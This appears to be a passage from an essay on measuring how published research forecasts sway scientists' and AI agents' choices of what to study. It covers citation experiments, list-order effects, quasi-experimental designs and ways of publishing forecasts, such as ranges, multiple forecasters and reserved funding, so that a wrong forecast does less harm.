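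Posts on Twitter seem to do less. In *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*, scientists with many followers tweeted randomly chosen papers. People downloaded these about three times as often as similar papers, but the scientists detected no rise in citations. *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* found no difference among 177 articles either, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Its one-year figures are compatible with a gain of up to about 30%.

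Even its place on a list can affect a paper's influence. The US National Bureau of Economic Research emails economists a weekly list of new papers in an effectively random order. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017), in *It's Good to Be First*, found that the paper at the top was about 30% more likely to be viewed, downloaded and cited.

A newspaper strike provided a natural version of the sealed test. The sociologist David Phillips found that medical papers covered by the *New York Times* received 73% more citations in their first year than similar papers, according to an announcement by his university (UCSD, 1991). During a strike in 1978, the newspaper's editors kept choosing papers to cover but sold no copies. Phillips found no sign that they were picking papers that would have been highly cited anyway, so the publicity itself seems to have increased citations. The strike lasted only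 about three months, so this evidence is limited. *Research on Reporting*, from the science writers' association NASW, notes that researchers seem to take press coverage as a sign of importance even in their own specialties.

Much larger trials are possible. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, randomised AI feedback across 31,020 preprints. Authors who were emailed feedback posted 12.55% more revisions in the following month, or about five more for every 1,000 papers. The other authors received no email, so some of the effect may have come from being reminded of the preprint rather than from the advice.

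AI systems now read research too, and they may be easier to sway. Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, had AI agents choose which of 114 economics papers to read in full. He took 20 papers of middling appeal and told some agents that five earlier agents had chosen a particular one, though he had assigned those choices at random. Agents selected the papers 60% of the time when told of these choices and 14% of the time otherwise. The reported choices contained no information about quality, so the whole difference was influence. However, all the agents were copies of one model and lost nothing by choosing a paper, whereas a lab committing five years to a research direction would presumably be more careful.

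### Tests without sealed forecasts

After a forecast is published, an analyst can no longer seal it but can still compare labs that saw it with labs that didn't. Those two groups may differ in other ways, so the comparison is more reliable if something close to chance decided which labs saw the forecast. Because researchers handle email differently at weekends, *Peer Review and the Diffusion of Ideas* (2025) compared peer-review invitations that journals sent on weekends with those sent on weekdays. It estimated that seeing an invitation led researchers to cite the manuscript's corresponding author an extra 0.02 to 0.03 times a year.

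If no such accident is available, the analyst can compare changes over time between labs that read a forecast and labs that did not. Suppose the first group increases the share of its work on a direction from 10% to 18%, while the second goes from 10% to 14%. If both groups would otherwise have changed equally, the forecast accounts for 4 percentage points of the first group's increase. *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* (2025) uses this kind of comparison to study new topics, because nobody can assign research topics at random. But labs that read forecasts may follow new trends sooner anyway, and labs that did not read the forecast may hear about it from those that did.

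A published list also has a cut-off. If the system publishes only directions that score above 80 out of 100, those scoring 79 and 81 should be almost equally promising, so a sudden jump in effort at 80 would suggest that labs were responding to the list. This is an example of a condition Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identified, in which forecasts change in steps while everything else changes smoothly. Few directions will score close to the cut-off, though, so the estimate of the list's influence may be rough.

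Dates can help separate a forecast's influence from its accuracy. If grant applications for a research direction were already rising before the forecast came out, the forecaster may have noticed the trend rather than caused it. A rise that began afterwards is better evidence of influence, unless a breakthrough at about the same time attracted the applicants. In either case, the rise does not show that the direction deserved the extra effort.

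Dividing results by effort helps separate a forecast's influence from its accuracy. If 30 published directions succeeded after 300 researcher-years of work and 20 others succeeded after 100, the published ones produced half as many successes per researcher-year. This adjustment avoids crediting a forecaster for successes that came from readers' extra work. But crowding lowers the return on each additional lab, so an excellent direction can look poor by this measure if too many labs followed the forecast. Comparing directions that received similar amounts of effort would be fairer.

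The easiest experiment is to change the order of the list of research directions. VoxEU's *order effects reading and citing academic papers* suggests randomising the order to counter the advantage of coming first. The organiser could also give each lab the same directions in a different random order and see whether labs favoured those at the top. This would show how easily the list swayed the labs, but not the list's total effect.

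### Designing a published forecast

A forecaster can also publish in a way that does less harm if the forecast is wrong. One option is to list the problems that need solving instead of the methods expected to succeed, as the chip roadmaps did with their red cells. For example, a forecaster might list the need for a cheaper way to detect errors in AI systems' reasoning. Labs could then try different methods, and a lab with an unusual idea could still show funders that the idea was relevant.

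Naming only a need often gives suppliers of complementary products too little detail to plan around. A resist maker that knows only that the industry needs finer features does not know which wavelength to prepare for. A badly chosen need can also misdirect every lab at once. Naming needs therefore seems best early on, before anyone has to build equipment for a particular method.

Comparing results with and without readers can show how much a forecast influences the outcome. In a simulation by Armstrong and O'Rourke, an invented company earns 6 if nobody sees a forecast of its profit, and 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × *p* if people see a forecast of *p*. The forecaster learned only from rounds in which its answer stayed hidden, so it got no reward for influencing the result. It learned to answer 6, but when people saw that answer, the profit was 7.8. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence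 Diagrams* (2019) describes the same design, in which a coin toss decides whether people read an answer or score it.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer describes a world where nobody has read it, which is not the world its readers are in. Under fairly simple assumptions, his alternative is to publish the range from the outcome with no forecast to the self-fulfilling value that repeated revisions would reach. For the company, that range is 6 to 10.5. The rule also stops a forecaster from choosing whichever self-fulfilling answer it prefers.

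But Heitzig's rule could prevent useful coordination. The five chip suppliers in the earlier example would take three years without a forecast, and a forecast of three years would also come true, so the rule would give only "three years" and leave out the better outcome of two years. He offers a wider version that includes every self-fulfilling value, but a supplier that read "two to three years" would not know which date the others were planning for. Ranges are more useful to a funder judging risk than to firms that must all be ready at the same time.

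Using several independent forecasters can reduce the damage from one system's mistakes, if their mistakes really are independent. Averaging *k* equally accurate forecasts whose errors have a correlation of *ρ* multiplies the variance of the error by

*ρ + (1 − ρ) / k*

Five independent forecasters would cut the variance by 80%, but five with a correlation of 0.8 would cut it by only 16%. The second case may be more realistic, since different companies' models tend to produce similar research proposals. The forecasters should at least answer before seeing one another's choices. In another of Chupilkin's experiments, AI agents that worked separately selected 90 of the 114 papers between them, while agents that could see earlier choices selected only 73. But forecasters who disagree leave labs without a single plan to coordinate on.

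Funders can also reserve money for work off the list. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the project a forecaster recommends along with a random one, and rewarding the forecaster for how much better its choice turns out. Suppose a funder gives 20 of its 100 grants to randomly chosen projects off the list. If listed projects succeed 30% of the time and the others 20%, the funder would expect two fewer successes per round than if it funded only listed projects. In return, it would get a comparison group and some protection against a bad list. The standard error after one round would be about 10 percentage points, so the funder would need more than eight rounds to detect the difference reliably. Applicants might also describe fashionable work as unfashionable to get the reserved money.

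Finally, a forecaster can set revision dates in advance, so that labs know when a mistaken recommendation will be reviewed. The dates should not be too close together. A supplier may need two years to build a tool, and will hesitate to start if the requirement could change in six months. Revising a forecast to match the latest results can also remove the pressure that made it useful, as in the earlier model in which a two-year target drifted back towards three. Li and colleagues recommend freezing forecasts before the predicted papers appear. Similarly, a forecaster that publishes a list could keep every old edition unchanged, which would prevent it from improving its record by rewriting its predictions.
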